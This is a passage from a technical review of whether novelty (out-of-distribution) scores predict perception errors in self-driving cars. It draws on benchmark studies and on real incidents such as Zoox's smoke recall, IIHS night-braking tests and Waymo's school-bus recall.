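Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested a novelty score against errors on real streets. They took three networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel, and ran them on Cityscapes images from other cities and on three other driving datasets. They scored each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the network's typical outputs for correctly labelled pixels of the predicted class. Because they used the network's outputs instead of its hidden features, the score partly reflects the network's confidence.

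They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas of each class, divided by the total area covered by either. Risk is one minus this number. They then discarded the pixels with the largest distances and tested whether the networks could keep the risk at or below 15% while labelling at least half the pixels. The ranges below cover the three networks, and the AUROC is for separating misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones.

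| Test images | Overlap | AUROC for errors | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Germany | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, USA | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the unfamiliar datasets, as expected if novelty tracks error, but so did the score's ability to separate wrong pixels from right ones. Its lowest AUROC on the Israeli images was 0.54, which is close to guessing. The score was therefore least useful for locating errors on the datasets that had the most of them. On several datasets, discarding more pixels raised the risk for one network, which means correct pixels were being removed faster than wrong ones.

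The setup favoured the score because Henriksson and colleagues set the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they note is infeasible in a running car. It also put the score at a disadvantage, because the datasets differ in camera angle and labelling rules as well as in streets. A2D2, for example, has a separate class for drivable cobblestones, so some of the measured errors may be differences in labelling. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling style, and the networks did best on it.

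Object detectors can appear much better at recognising the unfamiliar, but the leading example measures how uncertain they are about their most confident boxes. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) wanted a detector to reject a whole image when its output would be unreliable. They averaged the uncertainty (one minus confidence) of the detector's three most certain boxes. For two detectors trained on driving images, this average separated familiar from novel images with AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.976. Adding up the uncertainty of all the boxes instead gave 0.271 and 0.188, far worse than guessing.

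The target here was novelty, and the novel images were pictures with none of the objects that the detectors had learned, including photographs of plants and animals and close-ups of house numbers. Telling these from street scenes is much easier than finding a mistake in a street scene. The familiar images came from BDD100K, one of the datasets that Henriksson and colleagues counted as unfamiliar. (The training data differed, but so did the definition: Oksuz and colleagues counted a new street as familiar if it contained the same kinds of objects.)

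The average can also leave out the errors that matter most. If a street has three clearly visible cars and a pedestrian whom the detector misses, the three most certain boxes are all on cars. The image gets a low uncertainty score, and the missed pedestrian does not affect it.

Oksuz and colleagues also report a link between uncertainty and errors. For a detector trained on everyday photographs, they sorted images into ten bins by uncertainty and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. This supports using such scores, although each accuracy figure describes a whole bin of images.

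### Familiar scenes and uncertain decisions

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to motion planning, which decides where the car drives. Its planners worked from recorded scenes in which the positions of other road users were already known, so their errors are bad driving decisions rather than perception errors. Still, the experiment is unusual in scoring novelty and error separately on the same system.

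The study used nuPlan, a dataset with 73 labelled types of driving scenario. It classed the more common half of the types, which covers 95% of the data, as familiar and the rarer half as unfamiliar. It trained four planners on the familiar types only. One module scores how unlikely a scenario is given the training data, and another predicts whether the planned path will lead to an avoidable collision or leave the drivable area.

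In simulations where other road users react to the car, the novelty module recognised unfamiliar scenarios with an average AUROC of 0.82. The other module predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.76 and departures from the drivable area with 0.79. The team did not test whether its novelty score also predicted these violations. The older energy score was about equally weak on all three targets, averaging 0.65 for novelty, 0.66 for collisions and 0.67 for leaving the drivable area. For one planner, however, it reached 0.70 for novelty and only 0.56 for leaving the drivable area.

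Wang and colleagues then crossed the two judgements:

| | Certain decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scenario** | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Unfamiliar scenario** | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Their example of a familiar scenario with an uncertain decision is a left turn in dense traffic. The training data contained such turns, but the planner still chose a path that led to a collision. A novelty score alone would probably not flag this scene.

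In the main result, the combined system found 90.5% of the unsafe scenarios, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two single-score baselines. But the table above counts every unfamiliar scenario as unsafe, even when the planner drives through it without a violation. Such scenarios account for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points. This may be sensible caution in a moving car, but it assumes the link between novelty and error that a reviewer of flags wants to check.

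Scenarios with an uncertain decision contribute another 78.6 points when they are unfamiliar and only 1.2 when they are familiar. Wang and colleagues describe the uncertain cases as ones with driving violations. If that is literally true, the planners broke a rule in 88% of the unfamiliar scenarios that the system caught, which seems implausibly high. "Uncertain" may instead mean that the module predicted a violation. Either way, the 90.5% is not an estimate of how many driving errors the system would find.

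### Groups of scenes and single scenes

There is strong evidence that novelty tracks perception error across groups of scenes. The runway network got worse under every kind of damage, and the Cityscapes networks got worse on every other dataset. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo likewise found that a detector's recall falls as objects become rarer. A fleet's perception will therefore probably do worse in a new city than in a familiar one.

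Predicting which individual scenes contain errors is much harder than predicting average error rates. Suppose perception is wrong in 2% of scenes in the familiar city and 6% in the new one (the figures are invented), and the novelty score separates the two cities perfectly. The error rate is three times as high in the new city, and across many cities the correlation between average novelty and average error could be close to perfect. But if the operator flags every scene from the new city, perception is correct in 94% of the flagged scenes, and changing the threshold can't improve this if novelty scores within that city are unrelated to errors.

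The runway experiment shows the same effect with real data. Its figures cover 16 sets of images, one clean and 15 damaged. In each set, the error rate among the images that the novelty monitor flagged was at most 1.3 percentage points above the error rate for the whole set, and in six sets it was lower. So within any one condition, a flag from this monitor said almost nothing about whether the network was wrong. Mixing two conditions makes the monitor look far better:

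| Images | Flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Strongest out-of-focus blur | 100% | 62% | (none unflagged) |
| Both sets together | 60% | 55% | 20% |

In the mixed set, perception errors are almost three times as likely on flagged images as on unflagged ones, and the monitor catches 80% of all errors. Nearly all of this performance comes from distinguishing blurred images from clean ones.

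The law of total covariance separates the two effects. Let F be 1 if the monitor flags an image and 0 otherwise, W be 1 if the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, and G be the set that the image came from. Then

Cov(F, W) = E[Cov(F, W | G)] + Cov(E[F | G], E[W | G])

The first term on the right is the association between flags and errors within each set, averaged across the sets. The second is the association between the sets' flag rates and error rates. For the mixture in the table, the terms are about 0.001 and 0.084, so the difference between the sets accounts for about 99% of the total association.

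A test that mixes ordinary images with heavily altered ones therefore measures mostly the second term. Recordings from one city in ordinary weather vary much less from group to group, so the first term matters more for them. That term is not always close to zero. On clean runway images, 38% of the output monitor's flags were wrong, compared with 20% on all images, and on Cityscapes the pixel score separated correct from incorrect predictions quite well. Both scores use the network's own outputs.

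Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen by the user. This definition fits the group-level evidence, but it applies only to a set of images and a particular model, not to a single image. An operator could use it to notice that performance has dropped over a run of recordings from a new city, but would still need another way to find the scenes in which perception was wrong.

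## Why are many novel-looking scenes handled correctly?

Guérin and colleagues attribute correct results on novel inputs to generalisation, a term that covers several mechanisms. The unusual part of a scene may be irrelevant to the task. The network may have learned features that still work on the new input. Another sensor or an earlier frame may supply information missing from a single image. The car often needs only to detect that something of a certain size is in the way, not to identify it. Each mechanism can fail, so it helps to know which ones the car relies on in a given scene.

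### Changes that don't affect the answer

If a network's output does not depend on colour or lighting, even very strange colours or lighting will not change it. This is why the classifier in the two-feature example gave the same answer for the car in odd light.

Real networks rarely ignore an irrelevant feature completely. Suppose that classifier had also picked up a slight dependence on lighting, because its training photographs happened to show cars in brighter light than trucks. It now answers "car" whenever

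shape + 0.2 × lighting > 0

An average car has a shape value of 2. If the lighting value drops to −6, far darker than the training photographs, the sum is 0.8 and the answer is still right. At −12, the sum is −0.4 and the answer is wrong. For a boxier car with a shape value of 0.5, the answer is wrong even at −6, where the sum is −0.7. An irrelevant change reduces the margin by which the network was right, so the network misclassifies objects with the smallest margins first. As a street gets darker, a detector will probably miss a half-hidden pedestrian before it misses a fully visible one.

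A model's dependence on background can be much stronger than this. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that identifies objects partly by their background, even though the task doesn't require it. Because cooking equipment usually appears in kitchens, the robot may fail to identify a pan lying on a sofa.

### Features that carry over

A network trained on many thousands of pedestrians probably learns to respond to features such as an upright outline or a head above shoulders, and a person in unfamiliar clothes still has most of these. According to Sinha and colleagues, generalisation often improves most when engineers train bigger models on larger and more varied data, and when they teach a model what to ignore, for example by training it on altered copies of its training images.

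In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on altered copies of images helps a classifier. Without such training, its accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 54.4% on a test set that also contained corrupted photographs, artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, and newly collected photographs. Training with AugMix, which alters the training images, raised the second figure to 57.5%, a useful gain but only about a seventh of the loss.

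Foundation models, which learn from very large and varied image collections before being adapted to a task, seem to generalize further. Zhang and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to DINOv2, a model trained without labels. It beat a similarly sized network trained on ImageNet at naming familiar objects and in every test of novelty detection. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was much better at detecting images very unlike the familiar ones, but had no clear advantage when the new classes resembled the known ones.

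Those tests used general photographs, while Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested road scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They fitted a density score to a foundation model's features and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Their best overall combination of model and score flagged at least 92% of images taken in fog, in snow or at night, 65% of those taken in rain, and nearly all images of Indian roads.

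The features evidently keep a lot of information about weather and place, which makes them good for detecting novelty. But the monitor can't show whether a particular perception network handles the change. To find out, Keser and colleagues ran three ordinary segmentation networks, trained on Cityscapes, on the Indian images, almost all of which the monitor would flag. Averaged over the classes, the networks labelled 52% to 65% of the pixels correctly. That isn't nearly accurate enough for driving, but it is far from total failure.

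Keser and colleagues then discarded the three-quarters of the Indian images that the monitor scored as most novel. The overlap between predicted and labelled areas rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 34–46% to 38–51%, and the share of correctly labelled pixels rose by only 1.3 to 2.4 points. So the more novel Indian images were somewhat harder, but the networks did nearly as badly on the images closest to the training data. The experiment used foundation models only as monitors, and a perception system built on the same features might do considerably better in India.

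### Counting changed images as familiar

For years, most benchmarks either left out changed images of known objects or counted them as novel. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argued that a good model should generalise to such images and proposed counting them as familiar instead. Under this rule, a detector does well only if it flags new kinds of objects but not, for example, blurred photographs of known ones.

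Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on ImageNet once changed images counted as familiar, in a test where the new classes resembled the known ones. Maximum softmax probability, for example, fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662, was for a method that first sorts the classes into broader groups. Detectors have the same problem on roads. *ATTA* (2023) reports that earlier detectors often mistook the weather or lighting for the anomaly in a collection of road-anomaly images that includes snow, rain, fog and darkness.

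The full-spectrum rule exaggerates how many of these flags are false alarms. It counts every changed image as familiar, including the ones the classifier gets wrong, so a high score on a misclassified image is treated as a mistake even though it is a useful warning. Accuracy was 54.4% on the mixed test set and 76.2% on the ordinary photographs in it, so the classifier must have been wrong on more than 45.6% of the changed images.

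*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes failure detection, an alternative that in effect tests for classifier errors instead of novelty. A changed image counts as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly.

### Other sensors and earlier frames

A car usually relies on more than a single camera image. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness that ruins a camera image barely affects it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that on an unlit street the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 5%. If the misses are independent and the car reacts to either sensor, it misses only 0.5%. The miss rate would be higher for pedestrians behind parked vans, because a van blocks both sensors.

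Earlier frames help in much the same way. If a detector misses an object in a single frame with probability m, and the frames are independent, it misses the object in all n frames with probability mⁿ. With m = 0.5 and n = 5 this is about 3%. But a system that remembers everything it has detected also remembers its mistakes. If it sees something that isn't there with probability q per frame, the chance of at least one false detection is

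1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

which is 41% for q = 0.1 and n = 5. Memory makes misses rarer and false detections more common. In practice the frames are not independent, since the same dirt or glare is often present in all of them, so both effects are weaker than the formulas suggest.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found a memory for traffic signs in production cars. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

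### Locating an object without naming it

A car can avoid a dog that its detector has no class for, because lidar can measure where something is without any idea of what it is. A simple version works like this:

1. The lidar sends a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. An echo after t seconds means a surface at distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo after 200 billionths of a second comes from 30 metres away.
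2. Software estimates the road surface and removes the points that lie on it.
3. It divides the space around the car into small cells and keeps an estimate, for each cell, of the probability that something is there. An echo from a cell raises the estimate, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. If the cell starts at 50%, and a single echo would bring it to 70%, then three independent echoes give odds of (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7 to 1, or 93%.
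4. It joins neighbouring occupied cells into one object. Their extent gives the object's size, and comparing successive sweeps gives its speed.
5. The planner chooses a path that stays clear of the occupied cells.

None of these steps uses the object's class. If the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, its points are about 10 cm apart at 30 metres, so around 50 of them land on a dog 90 cm long and 60 cm tall. At 90 metres only about five do, which may be too few to separate from noise. Some newer systems estimate occupied space from camera images instead. They don't need the object's class either, but they learn to judge depth from training images, so an unfamiliar image can cause depth errors that lidar avoids by timing reflected light.

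Sorting objects into broad classes is a compromise between identifying them exactly and not classifying them at all. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* reported in 2015 that Google's test car sorted everything into pedestrians, cycles, vehicles and other objects. With so few classes, fewer mistakes are possible, and "other" is a correct label for a dog or a fallen ladder.

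However, size and position leave out some information the planner needs. An empty plastic bag can fill the same cells as a rock, so the car may brake hard unnecessarily. A post and a motionless child can look equally harmless, but only the child could step into the road. The car needs at least a rough class to predict that, although a wrong class often makes no difference to how it drives.

### Unusual vehicles

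An unusual vehicle is usually large and solid, has wheels, and drives along a lane like any other. The car can ignore most of what makes the vehicle unusual, such as its paint.

Novelty detectors sometimes flag familiar objects whose appearance has changed. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined networks that label street scenes pixel by pixel. Those that other researchers had trained to notice unknown objects often gave high uncertainty to cars in different colours and pedestrians in different clothes. Networks trained to generalise coped better with changed appearance but often missed unknown objects.

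Gao and colleagues tried to train a network to detect new objects and still recognize known objects that look unfamiliar. They pasted the outlines of new objects into the label maps of real training scenes, and an image generator painted a complete picture from each map, with varied weather, places and times of day. They then trained the network to be more uncertain about the new objects than about known ones, and about equally uncertain about a known object in its original and repainted forms. The method improved both detection and labelling on their test sets, which suggests that much of the confusion between a strange car and a strange object comes from the training and can be avoided.

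An odd vehicle becomes a problem when its unusual shape or movement matters for driving. If a van carries pipes that stick out two metres behind it, a detector may draw an accurate box around the van but leave out the pipes. Lidar may not help much, since thin pipes seen end-on return few points. A pickup being towed backwards is easy to recognise as a vehicle, but software that predicts motion from the way a vehicle faces may predict that it will move the wrong way. In both cases the class is right but the position or the forecast is wrong, so a reviewer who checks only the class would miss the error.

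### Pedestrians in costume

Google prepared for costumes by collecting examples. IndustryWeek reports that in 2015 it invited employees to bring their costumed children to a party at its headquarters, where they walked around a car so that its sensors could record them. The car should classify all of them as pedestrians, including a child dressed as a Minecraft character in painted cardboard boxes and a guest who looked like a papier-mâché Jupiter.

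Waymo, the company that grew out of the Google project, also credits experience. By 2019 it had driven 10 million miles on public roads. It wrote that it was using machine learning to teach its system to detect pedestrians however they look, including someone dressed as a spider with eight arms. It added that its cars drive more conservatively around children in any case. Waymo's account supports the explanation but doesn't show how often it holds, because the company gave no detection rates.

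The clearest evidence of clothing causing errors involves reflective strips, which are much more ordinary than a dinosaur suit. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark, with varying amounts of road lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at any level of lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped every time except once, when it still lost more than 80% of its speed.

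IIHS doesn't know why the Honda and Mazda failed. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confounded the sensors. People recognise a walking figure very quickly from such strips, so a human reviewer would hardly find the scene strange. Results varied among other cars too. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that when the motoring organisation AAA tested high-visibility clothing at night, the effects ranged from better crash avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

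These results come from driver-assistance systems, and a robotaxi with lidar may well do better. Still, they suggest that a costume is dangerous when it changes or hides the features the detector uses to recognise a person and no other sensor compensates. A child walking in cardboard boxes still has legs and moves like a child. If the child sits down on the kerb, those cues are gone, and a car that has classed the boxes as "other" has no basis for predicting that they will stand up.

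### Signs with stickers or graffiti

Signs are different because a coarse answer is nearly useless. Lidar can locate a flat metal disc two metres up at the roadside, but the disc's shape and position don't show what speed limit is painted on it. Reading signs therefore depends mainly on learned features and earlier frames.

Both seem to give real protection. Wang and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and drove four commercial car models towards them. Researchers had designed the stickers to make signs undetectable, so they were a far harsher test than graffiti. Yet the stickers worked in only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing the designs had reported on research models. For certain functions of certain cars, however, the stickers worked every time.

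The memory described above explains part of the gap. To hide a sign, a sticker must defeat the detector every time the car could have recognised and stored the sign. When Wang and colleagues included memory in their calculations, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

A false reading needs to occur only once to stay in the memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that deliberately designed images made the sign recognition of two production cars display a false speed limit or warning in 97% of runs, all on one sunny afternoon. This shows that someone can fool a car on purpose, but it is little evidence of how often vandalism or wear does so by accident.

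Ordinary graffiti should do less harm than a designed sticker of the same size, because nobody has optimised it against the detector. It causes an error when it covers the part of the sign that distinguishes one message from another. A short stroke can turn the 3 on a 30 sign into an 8, while a scrawl across the border leaves the number legible. Earlier frames don't correct this error, because the stroke is in all of them. They help more when the sign is legible only from some distances or angles. A sign just beyond a bend, visible for a second or two, gives the car fewer chances to read it correctly.

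### Odd lighting

Lighting is the most common difference that raises a scene's novelty score but that perception can ignore. Orange street light, for example, gives a camera image unusual colours but may leave every outline visible. Lighting can also remove information that perception needs, as on an unlit road, where an image of a person in black may contain almost no outline.

The IIHS tests quantify the second situation. The table shows crosswalk illumination and the average speed reduction from 25 mph with low beams on. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

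| Car and dummy's clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, black or white | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams, no road lighting and a dummy in black, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%. So more light usually helped when the dummy wore black. But the Honda did worse at 20 lux than at 10 when the dummy wore white, and extra light made the Mazda slightly worse. A score based on how dark the image is would predict these failures badly. It would also have flagged the Subaru's scenes, all of which the car handled correctly.

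Automatic braking systems have improved at night. An earlier study of real crashes, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, found no difference in pedestrian crash risk on unlit roads at night between cars with and without automatic braking. According to AASHTO Journal, impact avoidance at night in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Night driving was equally dark in both years, so a fixed measure of how unusual a night scene looks would have given the same score, even though the systems avoided more impacts in 2025.

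Odd lighting usually causes an error only when something else also makes the pedestrian harder to detect, such as dark clothing, dipped headlights or an object partly hiding them. Glare alone can cause an error if it saturates the part of the image where the pedestrian is, but lidar or an earlier frame may still show the person.

### Smoke in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, all four mechanisms failed to keep an unoccupied robotaxi from driving into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, described the event in a filing to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Nobody had cordoned off the scene with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and firefighters then placed cones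 across two of the three lanes. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

Nobody was hurt, and Zoox told the regulator that it knew of no other event of this kind. It recalled the software in all 105 of its cars because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that the head of US road safety had just criticised a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders.

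The filing leaves the cause field blank, so it isn't clear which part of the software failed. Smoke is harder to handle than an irrelevant change of style, such as a costume, because it hides what the car needs to see. Features learned from fire engines and firefighters don't help if neither is visible. Dense smoke blocks the camera's view and scatters laser light, and earlier frames add little if the smoke was already there when the scene came into range.

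Labeling smoke as either "obstacle" or "clear road" also fails. If the software treats the smoke as a solid obstacle, the car will stop for every puff of exhaust or steam. If it filters the smoke out, as it must to drive past a steaming manhole, the space behind can look empty. The software should instead treat that space as unknown and slow the car down early.

The filing says Zoox's new software improves an "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. A novelty score might well have flagged the recording, but the public account doesn't say whether Zoox used one, or how many other smoky scenes its cars had driven past without difficulty. Zoox first notified NHTSA of the recall on 8 July and released the new software on 15 July. In the meantime, it strengthened its measures for keeping the cars away from active fires.

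## Why do familiar-looking scenes cause errors?

Perception models also make mistakes on images from the same source as their training data. When Ferreira and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the best network on Cityscapes reached an average overlap of 84.5% between predicted and labelled areas, and the best ImageNet classifier classified close to 91% of test photographs correctly. In Guérin and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect novelty detector missed some errors because they occurred on such images. These errors have several causes, and in some cases the scene is less familiar than it looks.

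### Too little information

A distant or half-hidden object may produce very little sensor data. At 30 metres, a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would put almost 80 points on a fully visible adult. If the adult is standing between two parked cars with only the head and one shoulder showing, and the visible part measures 30 by 40 cm, it would get about 11 points. At 60 metres it would get only about 3, and a wing mirror could produce much the same 3 points.

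When different objects produce the same reading, more training can't remove the error. Let η be the probability that a pedestrian is present, given the sensor reading. The best possible yes-or-no answer is then wrong with probability

min(η, 1 − η)

Suppose that, among readings that look alike, 60% come from pedestrians and the rest from mirrors and street furniture. An ideal detector labels them all "pedestrian" and is wrong 40% of the time. If the training set contained thousands of these readings, a novelty score wouldn't flag them, but a confidence score might, because the detector's top probability is only 0.6.

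A car can also lose information it once had. One of the two recalls Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. It isn't clear whether the software lost track of the officer or wrongly treated the instruction as over.

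The collision with a child in Santa Monica also involved an obstructed view on an ordinary street. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five cars queuing near a school at about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. The child got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The board has not determined the cause. If Waymo is right that its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, a better detector would have gained little time.

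### Small cues

Some of the most important information in a street scene takes up very few pixels. Whether a traffic light's lamp is lit can decide whether a car has to stop, but the lamp may be only about 20 cm across. A camera with 2,000 by 1,000 pixels and a field of view 60 degrees wide would record that lamp at 60 metres as a disc about 6 pixels wide, or about 32 of its 2 million pixels.

Such a difference barely changes a score for the whole image. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds a lit lamp as a dark one, getting all 32 of the lamp's pixels completely wrong. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, this adds 0.000016 to the average squared error. Rebuilding the whole image too dark by 0.01 adds 0.0001, about six times as much, although it changes nothing that matters to a driver.

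Scoring small regions separately avoids the dilution but doesn't solve the problem. Red and green lamps are both familiar objects, so neither should get a high novelty score. If the network confuses them, the useful warning is its uncertainty about the colour. But it may not register any uncertainty, since neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

Brake lights and school bus stop arms pose the same problem. A parked bus looks almost the same on camera whether its arm is out or folded, but the car must wait if the arm is out.

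### Weak subgroups

A detector can be good at finding pedestrians on average and bad at finding pedestrians who are kneeling. If w_g is the share of pedestrians in subgroup g and m_g is the share of that subgroup the detector misses, its overall miss rate is

m = Σ_g w_g m_g

Suppose 2% of pedestrians are kneeling, and the detector misses 40% of them and 3% of other pedestrians. The overall miss rate is 3.7%, so an engineer who looks only at the average would see little wrong, even though kneeling pedestrians account for more than a fifth of all misses.

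*HiBug2* (2025), which presents a method for finding such subgroups, offers evidence that different detectors have similar weak points. The study ran four detectors on the cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a set of German street images, and grouped the objects by combinations of three attributes. Each detector did poorly on between 2,014 and 4,808 subgroups. The study then compared the tenth of subgroups on which each detector's boxes fitted the labels worst. These lists overlapped by 86% on average, whereas unrelated lists would have overlapped by 10% at most.

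The same comparison for three image classifiers gave an overlap of only 31%. *HiBug2* attributes the detectors' shared failures to the difficulty of the task, and the classifiers' shared failures more to their training data. That seems plausible, because a car behind a van is hard for every detector. But all four detectors were scored against the same labels, and a badly drawn label makes every detector look wrong. One distant, half-hidden car can also belong to many of the thousands of subgroups, so they aren't all separate weaknesses.

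If detectors perform poorly on mostly the same subgroups, comparing their outputs will reveal fewer errors than an engineer might hope. When two models miss the same pedestrian, they agree, so a search for disagreement won't flag the scene, whether the models are separate detectors or members of an ensemble.

It can be hard to tell which attribute causes the errors. A kneeling person is shorter than a standing one, so a detector that does poorly on small objects will also seem to do poorly on kneeling people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians grouped by pose and by how much of them was hidden, and checked whether the differences persisted among pedestrians of similar height in the image. It found biases related to pose. An engineer needs to check for the effect of height before ordering more pictures of kneeling people, because more pictures of distant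 people might help just as much.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it usually accompanies the right answer. The household robot used a shortcut when it identified a pan partly by the kitchen around it. A car's detector might similarly learn that pedestrians in the road are usually on striped crossings.

Suppose such a detector adds up its evidence and reports a pedestrian when the total exceeds 2.5. A clear human outline adds 4, a faint outline adds 1, and crossing stripes add 2.

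| | On a striped crossing | Elsewhere in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear outline | 6: detected | 4: detected |
| Faint outline | 3: detected | 1: missed |
| No pedestrian | 2: nothing reported | 0: nothing reported |

The shortcut affects the answer only when the outline is faint, for example when someone in dark clothes crosses at dusk. Suppose 90% of pedestrians in the road are on crossings and 10% have faint outlines, independently of where they are. The detector then misses 1% of pedestrians. If it ignored the stripes and kept the same threshold, it would miss 10%. The shortcut helps on average, so training favours it and a test on data from the same source makes it look good.

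The pedestrians the model misses aren't especially novel. One in ten pedestrians in the training set is away from a crossing, and one in ten has a faint outline. Even pedestrians with both traits make up 1% of the examples, so a novelty score is unlikely to flag them.

### Wrong labels

Labelling mistakes can teach a detector the wrong answer for scenes it has seen many times. Return to the sparse lidar readings between parked cars, 60% of which come from pedestrians. Suppose the people who labelled the training data overlooked 40% of those pedestrians. The share of such readings with the label "pedestrian" is then

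0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36

A detector that learns these labels perfectly will output "no pedestrian" every time. Its error rate on these readings rises from 40% to 60%, and all of the errors are now missed pedestrians. More data from the same labellers would not help, and it would make a novelty score even less likely to flag these readings, because the training set would contain more of them.

Wrong labels can also make a correct output look like an error. Experts used *VISLIX* (2025), a tool that groups a vision model's errors and describes each group in words, to examine 13 groups of images on which a car detector made errors, and the causes were mixed. One group showed cars partly behind buses, fences or windows, and poor labelling was the likely cause. Two others showed cars at exhibitions and similar places, often with their bonnets open, and included images unlike the training data. One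 expert also found mislabelled data and set aside several truck images.

These were judgements about groups of pictures, not controlled tests, and they don't show what share of errors had each cause. They still give engineers a reason to check the label before concluding that the detector failed. Retraining on a wrong label could make the detector worse.

### Familiar objects in a misleading arrangement

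Suppose a truck ahead is carrying traffic lights to a building site. The car's detector can recognize trucks and traffic lights, and it draws an accurate box around each. But the software wrongly treats the lights on the truck as signals for the car's lane.

Whether this counts as a perception error depends on what the developers require the perception system to do. If it only has to detect a traffic light 20 metres ahead, its output is correct and a later step makes the mistake. If it also has to identify which signals apply to the car, its output is wrong.

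The scene is unusual only in how its parts fit together. Its probability splits into two terms:

−log p(scene) = −log p(objects) − log p(arrangement | objects)

Suppose traffic lights and a truck appear together in one city scene out of 20. With natural logarithms, the first term is 3.0. If the lights are on the truck in only one in a million of those scenes, the second term is 13.8. A score based only on which objects are present is 3.0 whether the lights hang over the junction or lie on the truck. Schmidt and colleagues averaged a network's features over the whole image, which discards much of the information about position, though each feature may still contain some information about its surroundings.

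Scoring objects one at a time doesn't help, because each object is ordinary. The autoencoder that Rausch and colleagues tested on unseen digits failed for a similar reason: the digits were made of strokes it had already learned.

Ferreira and colleagues note that neither removing noise from the image nor adding a backup sensor deals with this kind of problem. A second camera would show the same lights on the same truck. The software needs some knowledge of how signals work, such as that a working traffic light doesn't move along the road.

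### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Some failures in ordinary scenes are not perception errors. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have features meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path. The filing's field for the cause is blank, but Waymo's description attributes the failure to prediction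 and the resulting decision, not to perception.

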